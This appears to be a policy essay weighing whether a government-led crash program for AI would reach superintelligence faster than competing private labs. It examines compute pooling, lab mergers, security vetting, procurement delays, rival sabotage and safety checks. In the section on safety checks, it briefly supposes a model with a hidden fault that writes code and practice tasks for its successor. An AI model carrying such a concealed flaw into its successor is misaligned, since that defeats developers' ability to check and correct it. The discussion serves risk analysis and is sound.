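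Erdil doubts that the loop can run very far on existing chips. An explosion would require AI to keep finding much better ways to use the same compute, and roughly the same real data, through many orders of magnitude of improvement. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil still expects AI to improve in the meantime, and predicts that by next year it will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and fold laundry at about human speed.

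The comparison with mathematics is weakest on how much computing it takes to test an idea, which is also where Erdil's doubts are strongest. A computer can check a formal proof with very little work, so an AI can try enormous numbers of ideas. Finding out whether a training method works at full scale can take weeks on a large cluster. If small experiments predict the results of large ones well, AI research resembles mathematics, and Patel is probably right. If they often predict them badly, progress will depend on the supply of chips. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates correspond roughly to these two possibilities. Erdil's own 2024 work with Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho found that returns to research might be high enough for an explosion, but that the evidence was mixed.

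The doubling at Anthropic shows that AI greatly helps researchers who are also getting more compute every year. It doesn't show how they would fare with a fixed amount, which is what the software-only argument assumes. Patel's case for fast progress seems strong, but the evidence for a long explosion on fixed hardware is much weaker.

### What a state's compute adds

AI labs could probably put extra chips from a government to use immediately. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early signs that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. The computing assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but researchers quickly found other uses for about 85% of the freed computing, though the new experiments may have been less valuable than the original ones.

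How much time those chips would save depends on how strong the feedback loop is. Suppose it could produce ten years of ordinary progress in six months on one company's machines. With 3.5 times the chips, more AI copies could run more experiments, cutting the six months to 1.7 at best, a saving of a little over four months. If some parallel work is wasted and progress rises only with the square root of effort, the saving is less than three months. And if combining the labs' different chips and software took six months, the company would have finished by the time the pooled machines were ready.

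With a strong loop, a state can therefore save very little time after AI reaches human level at research. It could still gain by acting earlier to start the loop sooner. At the old rates, pooling the chips would put a project about seven months ahead. If the doubling that METR found at Anthropic applied to effective compute across the leading labs, that lead would shrink to less than four months, because companies would make the same progress in half the time. A state might do better if the law made companies wait between models but exempted the state's own program.

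Even a short lead could matter a lot to a state that feared a rival. If AI systems made ten years of progress in six months, a project one month ahead would lead by as much progress as normally takes 20 months. A government might reasonably pay for that lead, but the capability would still arrive only a month sooner.

If the loop is weak because compute is scarce, a state's chips save more time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models an extreme case in which methods improve only as fast as experimental compute allows. In that case, a project with 3.5 times a company's compute would start with the same seven-month lead, but its extra experiments would find better methods sooner. The lead would gradually grow to 11 months, the time the company would need to reach the same amount of compute if its compute grew fourfold a year. If that growth slowed to 2.5-fold, the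 lead would approach 16 months. The state would have to keep adding chips as the companies did, or the lead would disappear.

The loop could also be weak because AI can't yet do some part of the research, such as judging which results will hold up in larger models. More chips would then mostly produce more results for the same few people to interpret. With σ at 0.5, a state that pooled only the machines would speed up research about 1.6 times. To get much closer to 3.5 times, it would also need the labs' best researchers.

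## What military organization adds and costs

The leading AI labs are rival companies, so a government that wanted all their best researchers would have to merge their research teams or hire people away. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects a merger. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the labs will agree, under some pressure, to join a national effort with close ties to the military. He expects Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site and accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave.

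Aschenbrenner's reasons for a government project are mostly about control. He thinks that no chief executive should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, and that companies can't protect their models from Chinese spies. He also thinks a project with a clear lead could stop to fix a dangerous model, while competing labs might keep going. Any time saved would come from putting the best scientists together and using every available chip. He expects the government to be late and clumsy, as it was with the atomic bomb. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 for his research, and his colleague Leo Szilard believed that slow officials delayed the bomb by at least a year.

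In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a looser "Manhattan Project-like program." Congress would fund AI, cloud and data center companies through multiyear contracts, and the Pentagon would give their orders its highest priority rating. The companies would stay separate, which would avoid the difficulties of a merger but lose the time they could save by pooling their chips.

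### Merging the labs

Pooling the five leading labs' chips would put a project about seven months ahead in effective compute, by the earlier estimates. A merger would also pool methods that the labs now hide from each other. Nobody outside the labs knows how much those methods would help, but the leading labs usually match each other's advances within months, so they have probably found many of the same ideas already.

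Google has tried a merger of this kind. In April 2023 it combined its two AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, and the merged lab released its first Gemini model that December. The merger didn't stop the work, though we can't tell whether the separate labs would have been faster. It was also an easy case, because both labs already had the same owner and used the same chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have different shareholders, hardware and software, and Anthropic's founders started their company after leaving OpenAI in a disagreement over its direction.

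Separate labs also provide some protection against mistakes. If OpenAI did lose two years to failed attempts at larger pretraining runs, its rivals kept going. The same mistake in a single national project would have held up everyone.

In a January 2026 memorandum on AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, ranked competition above central planning and credited small competing teams with America's lead in commercial AI.

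### Vetting the staff

Most of the staff on a secret project would need security clearances. In 2024 a first Top Secret clearance took about eight months on average. If researchers had to wait that long before starting, the project would lose more time than it gained from pooling chips. Managers can grant temporary clearances or overrule their security officers. General Leslie Groves overruled his in July 1943, when he ordered a clearance for Robert Oppenheimer despite Oppenheimer's Communist associations. Oppenheimer had already been running the Los Alamos laboratory for months. A state in a hurry would probably make similar exceptions and accept the security risk.

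Many researchers couldn't get a security clearance, because it normally requires American citizenship. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025), who run a company that advises the US government on AI security, Gladstone AI, report that a large fraction of researchers at the leading American labs are Chinese nationals. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degree in China. Some of them have since become citizens, and the labs' staff may differ from this wider group, so the figure only roughly indicates how many people a project might lose.

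Such a loss could cancel most of the benefit of the extra chips. In the earlier formula with σ at 0.5, a shortage of researchers limits what compute can do. One lab with 3.5 times the chips and the same staff would make progress about 1.6 times as fast. If 38% of its staff left or failed vetting, it would progress only 1.05 times as fast. If a merger also multiplied the staff by 3.5 and then lost 38% of them, progress would still be about 2.7 times as fast. These losses will matter less as AI takes over more of the research.

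Some people who could get a clearance would refuse to join. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video. About a dozen resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within days. AI companies have since become more willing to work with the military, and in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight of them to put their AI on its classified networks. But moving to a guarded site would be a much bigger sacrifice for a researcher than working for a company that sells a model to the Pentagon.

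### Need to know

In a secret project, managers often tell people only what they need for their own task. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that young technicians at Los Alamos ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers were for, and finished three problems in nine months. After he got permission to tell them about the bomb, they began working at night, invented better procedures and finished nine problems in three months. Feynman thought that knowing the purpose had made the difference, though some of the gain came from running several problems at once, and the story relies on his memory.

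Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to let scientists inside Los Alamos discuss the whole project freely. An AI project could do the same and keep secrets only from outsiders, but it would still lose some exchange of ideas with them. For example, Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. The leading labs now publish little about their best methods, so a state project would give up less openness today than in 2017. Secrecy would also restrict the AI agents that now do much of the research, since an agent on a classified network can't freely search the internet or download new software.

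### Fewer leaks

In return for these losses, a state could protect AI research better from spies. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab employees, intelligence professionals and data center builders, and concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. A researcher at one lab told them about a running joke that it was "the leading Chinese AI lab", because China was probably spying on everything it did. They think America has no lead over China until its labs are secure.

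Stopping leaks keeps a rival from catching up, which may matter more to a government than saving time, but it doesn't make the project faster. Preventing sabotage, however, would avoid a delay. Harris and Harris describe a scenario in which Chinese agents see that an American lab is close to building superintelligence, copy what they need, and then quietly damage the lab's work while Chinese companies finish building their own.

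Harris and Harris say the security measures would take months to years, and replacing Chinese-made parts in data centers would take years. They want a new data center with security built in from the start. Even a very fast project of that size normally takes about 16 months, and the computing power of the largest private data center has been doubling every seven months. If that continued, the largest private data center would be nearly five times as powerful by the time the secure site opened. A state could use existing sites while it built the new one, but it would then be training its most valuable models at sites Harris and Harris consider unsafe.

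### Buying at the Pentagon's pace

A military service normally begins planning its budget about two years before it gets the money. If companies' compute grows fourfold a year, it grows sixteenfold in that time, so a budget that could have doubled a company's compute when planning began would add only about 6% when the money arrived. Congress can move much faster in an emergency, as it did for Covid vaccines.

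In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in May that his office had cut the time to award some contracts from years to as little as 45 days. Such contracts are exempt from most normal procurement rules. Stanley also admitted that older programs too often delivered systems that were obsolete on arrival or solved the wrong problem. Project Maven, which began in 2017, was only becoming a department-wide program in 2026.

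Hegseth, the defense secretary, went further in his January strategy. He created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law, and he told the department to use special hiring and pay powers. Officials who refuse the AI office's requests for data must justify the refusal within seven days. But Hegseth can't waive laws, and *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) points out that the 2026 defense authorization act imposes binding requirements of its own.

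The strategy also requires the AI office to get vendors' newest models to the troops within 30 days of their public release. This would be a great improvement for a department that has worked with much older software. But even if the office meets that deadline, the military could get a model up to a month after the public does.

Reorganizations have also taken time. The January document was the department's third AI-acceleration strategy in four years, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). The Pentagon created the AI office in 2022 by merging several older units, then moved it into another directorate in 2025. An article published by George Washington University describes procurement, ethics and personnel problems and notes that the office has changed its mission several times. Some analysts feared that the latest move would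 sideline AI efforts, but the office's acting deputy, Andrew Mapes, says in Federal News Network's *CDAO's Andrew Mapes on accelerating AI adoption departmentwide* (2026) that the move lets staff work faster. A national AI project would be much larger than anything this office has run.

### Secrecy and China's builders

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Lawfare, 2025), Matt Chessen, a former diplomat, and Craig Martell argue for an open, civilian program modeled on Apollo. Martell knows the military alternative well because he was the first person to hold Stanley's job. The two think secrecy would make the public suspicious of AI, which would lead to heavy regulation and slow adoption. Their example is nuclear power. By their count it has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years, but the public still associates it with the bomb.

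This argument is more about how widely people would use AI than how soon somebody could build it. Distrust could still slow construction, since voters who fear a secret military AI are less likely to accept its data center or power lines. Chessen and Martell also want the open program to fund approaches to AI that companies neglect, which would help speed up progress if the present methods stopped working.

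They also warn that China might win a race to build huge projects. China planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035, and they write that it adds five times as much generating capacity a year as the United States. This is less of a worry for an American government at present because China is mainly short of chips, not electricity. Chessen and Martell expect China to make up for the shortage by using older chips in larger numbers and more efficiently. If that works, or if export controls weaken, the ability to build power plants quickly could decide who has more compute.

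### Sabotage and escalation

Rivals may also try to sabotage the project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue that no major power would let another acquire superintelligence unopposed. A rival would first spy on the project, then use cyberattacks to spoil training runs or damage chips, and might bomb the data centers as a last resort. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think a Manhattan Project for AI would provoke this reaction, and that its data centers would be too large to hide from satellites.

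Rivals could delay the project by as much time as a state could save. If they had an even chance of setting it back by a year, the expected delay would be six months, while pooling the labs' chips would save only about seven.

But a private lab close to superintelligence would frighten China too. Stanley reports that Iran struck commercial data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain with drones and missiles in 2026, in retaliation for American attacks. Private ownership therefore doesn't protect a data center in a war, and a government might defend its sites better than a company could. Rivals would also have to know which training run to stop, and a project spread across many sites could recover from losing one. An official national project would probably give rivals more time to prepare and a stronger reason to start their own programs, because it would announce America's intentions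 before any lab had shown that superintelligence was near.

### Safety checks

Any check that makes developers wait slows them down, but how much depends on what they have to stop doing. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order under which companies may give the government early access to their most advanced models. Tech Policy Press reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days of access before wider release and the final order allows 30. Fortune (2026) reports that Trump had canceled the signing of the earlier version because he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The order rules out mandatory licensing. This kind of review delays customers more than researchers, because a company can keep using the model internally while officials test it.

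In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that when a lab has a much stronger model, it should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. He also wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testers, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

During the wait, researchers could keep working with their older model. If the new model would make research *f* times as fast, then

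time lost = wait × (1 − 1/*f*)

A wait of 60 to 90 days delays progress by 30 to 45 days when *f* is 2, and by 54 to 81 days, nearly the full wait, when *f* is 10. A rule like this would slow AI down most when AI was improving fastest, which is presumably when Amodei would most want the time.

Over three such models, with *f* at 2, the waits would delay a company by three to four and a half months. Without any extra chips or researchers, a state project exempt from the rule would gain that much time on the companies, but only because the law had slowed them down. It would also run the risks that the law was meant to reduce.

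A centralized project would also need safeguards that a private lab doesn't, because it would put so much power in a few hands. Harris and Harris want a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons, so that no one person or small group could use the AI unchecked. They also want the project to test its methods for controlling AI before deciding which abilities to develop. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar recommend explicit rules against illegal use, technical measures to enforce them, and oversight shared among several institutions. Approvals from several officials might take days or weeks. That delay would be small for a single decision, but it would add up in a project that had to make hundreds of them.

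Aschenbrenner imagines a longer stop, in which leaders must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months after ambiguous results from tests of a model's alignment (whether it reliably pursues the goals its developers intend). A project seven months ahead could delay twice and still be a month ahead. This may well be the best use of a lead, but it would use up most of the time saved.

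A common argument for safety checks is that skipping them can lose more time than it saves. In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen and had not classified the test as hazardous. NASA then took 20 months to redesign the spacecraft and fly a crew, although work on the rocket and lunar module continued. The Pentagon began producing the F-35 fighter before it had finished testing the design, and then had to modify planes it had already bought. Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's acting head of procurement, called this early start "acquisition malpractice" in 2012.

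A 75-day check would save time on average if it lowered the chance of a 20-month setback by more than about 12 percentage points. Nobody knows the probabilities for AI, but a flaw could cause an especially long delay when models help build their successors. If a model with a hidden fault has written code and practice tasks for the next one, developers may have to search both models for the fault, or go back to an older model they trust. Other work can continue during the checks. Operation Warp Speed saved months by overlapping the stages of vaccine trials without skipping any.

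In his strategy, Hegseth tells the department to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". He may be right about a logistics tool whose output officers check before acting on it, but the argument is much weaker for an AI that is designing a more powerful AI.

### What the US government is doing

None of the government's publicly known programs trains frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. The government mostly buys those models from companies and adapts them. The January strategy has classified annexes, so outsiders can't rule out a secret effort. But a training run as big as the companies' largest would be hard to hide.

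The Genesis Mission sounds most like a crash program. In the November 2025 order that launched it, reprinted in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, Trump called for an effort comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The Energy Department runs the mission, which aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade, according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. Its purpose is to speed up science with AI, and any speedup of AI itself would be a side effect. The department trains specialized models for fields such as materials and fusion, but it builds its research agents on the best models from American companies, according to its *Genesis Mission Models Team*.

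The nearest thing to a government model is Genesis-Science-1, an open-weight model for scientists that anyone will be able to download and run. The Department of Energy (2026) announced it in August with Arcee, an American lab whose largest existing model has 400 billion parameters. The department invited outsiders to contribute scientific text, practice tasks and rubrics, which must pass five stages of review. It gave the first contributors of text two weeks from the application deadline to deliver. That is quick for a government, though the program is small compared with the labs' own.

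The companies also provide part of the mission's funding. In October, 11 of them committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $2.4 billion a day on capital investment.

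The Pentagon's explicit policy is not to compete with the labs. Stanley told Congress that his office should use private investment rather than try to outspend it. A national security memorandum that Trump signed in June takes the same approach. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum tells agencies to adapt commercial and open-source models from several vendors, build high-security computing centers and set up a reserve of outside experts.

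The Pentagon's planned "AI Arsenal" could eventually change this. Stanley said it would include national computing centers of at least 100 megawatts, where the department could train very large models on classified data. At OpenAI's ratio of chips to power at the end of 2025, 100 megawatts would run about 90,000 H100-equivalents. In 100 days at 40% utilization, they could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly less than xAI used for Grok 3 in early 2025. Newer chips might double that. Such a center could produce a useful military model, but it would still be far behind the companies unless it were much larger than 100 megawatts.

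In late September Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". He gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The Energy Department adopted the new name within days and has applied it to a first-year group of 297 research projects (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*). Some experts call the name more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). The change adds no computing power, and it will make it harder to tell from official documents whether the government is pursuing superintelligence in the usual sense.

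Trump signed an accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, X and Nvidia at about the same time. The one-page accord is voluntary, although he called it "morally binding". According to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026), it asks companies to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor, and give a committee of independent directors oversight of the results. These checks would take staff time, but they need not delay a model because the accord sets no waiting period. The accord also doesn't merge the labs or pool their chips.

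### China's programs

Stanley cites estimates that the Chinese state has invested $150–300 billion in energy and computing infrastructure over recent decades, compared with tens of billions in coordinated federal spending in the United States. Even the higher figure is less than half of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expected to spend in 2026 alone. Harris and Harris thought Chinese infrastructure plans worth about $250 billion, adjusted for local prices, might be the first step towards a national superintelligence project.

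China's publicly known AI efforts look more like industrial policy than a military program. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, in financing for the AI industry over five years. That August the government published its "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through most of the economy by 2030. Companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot train the country's leading models, much as private labs do in America.

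The Chinese government has more power to direct those companies, and using it has already delayed one of them. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that, after the success of DeepSeek's R1 model early that year, officials encouraged the company to train its successor on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training, and the new model missed its planned release in May.
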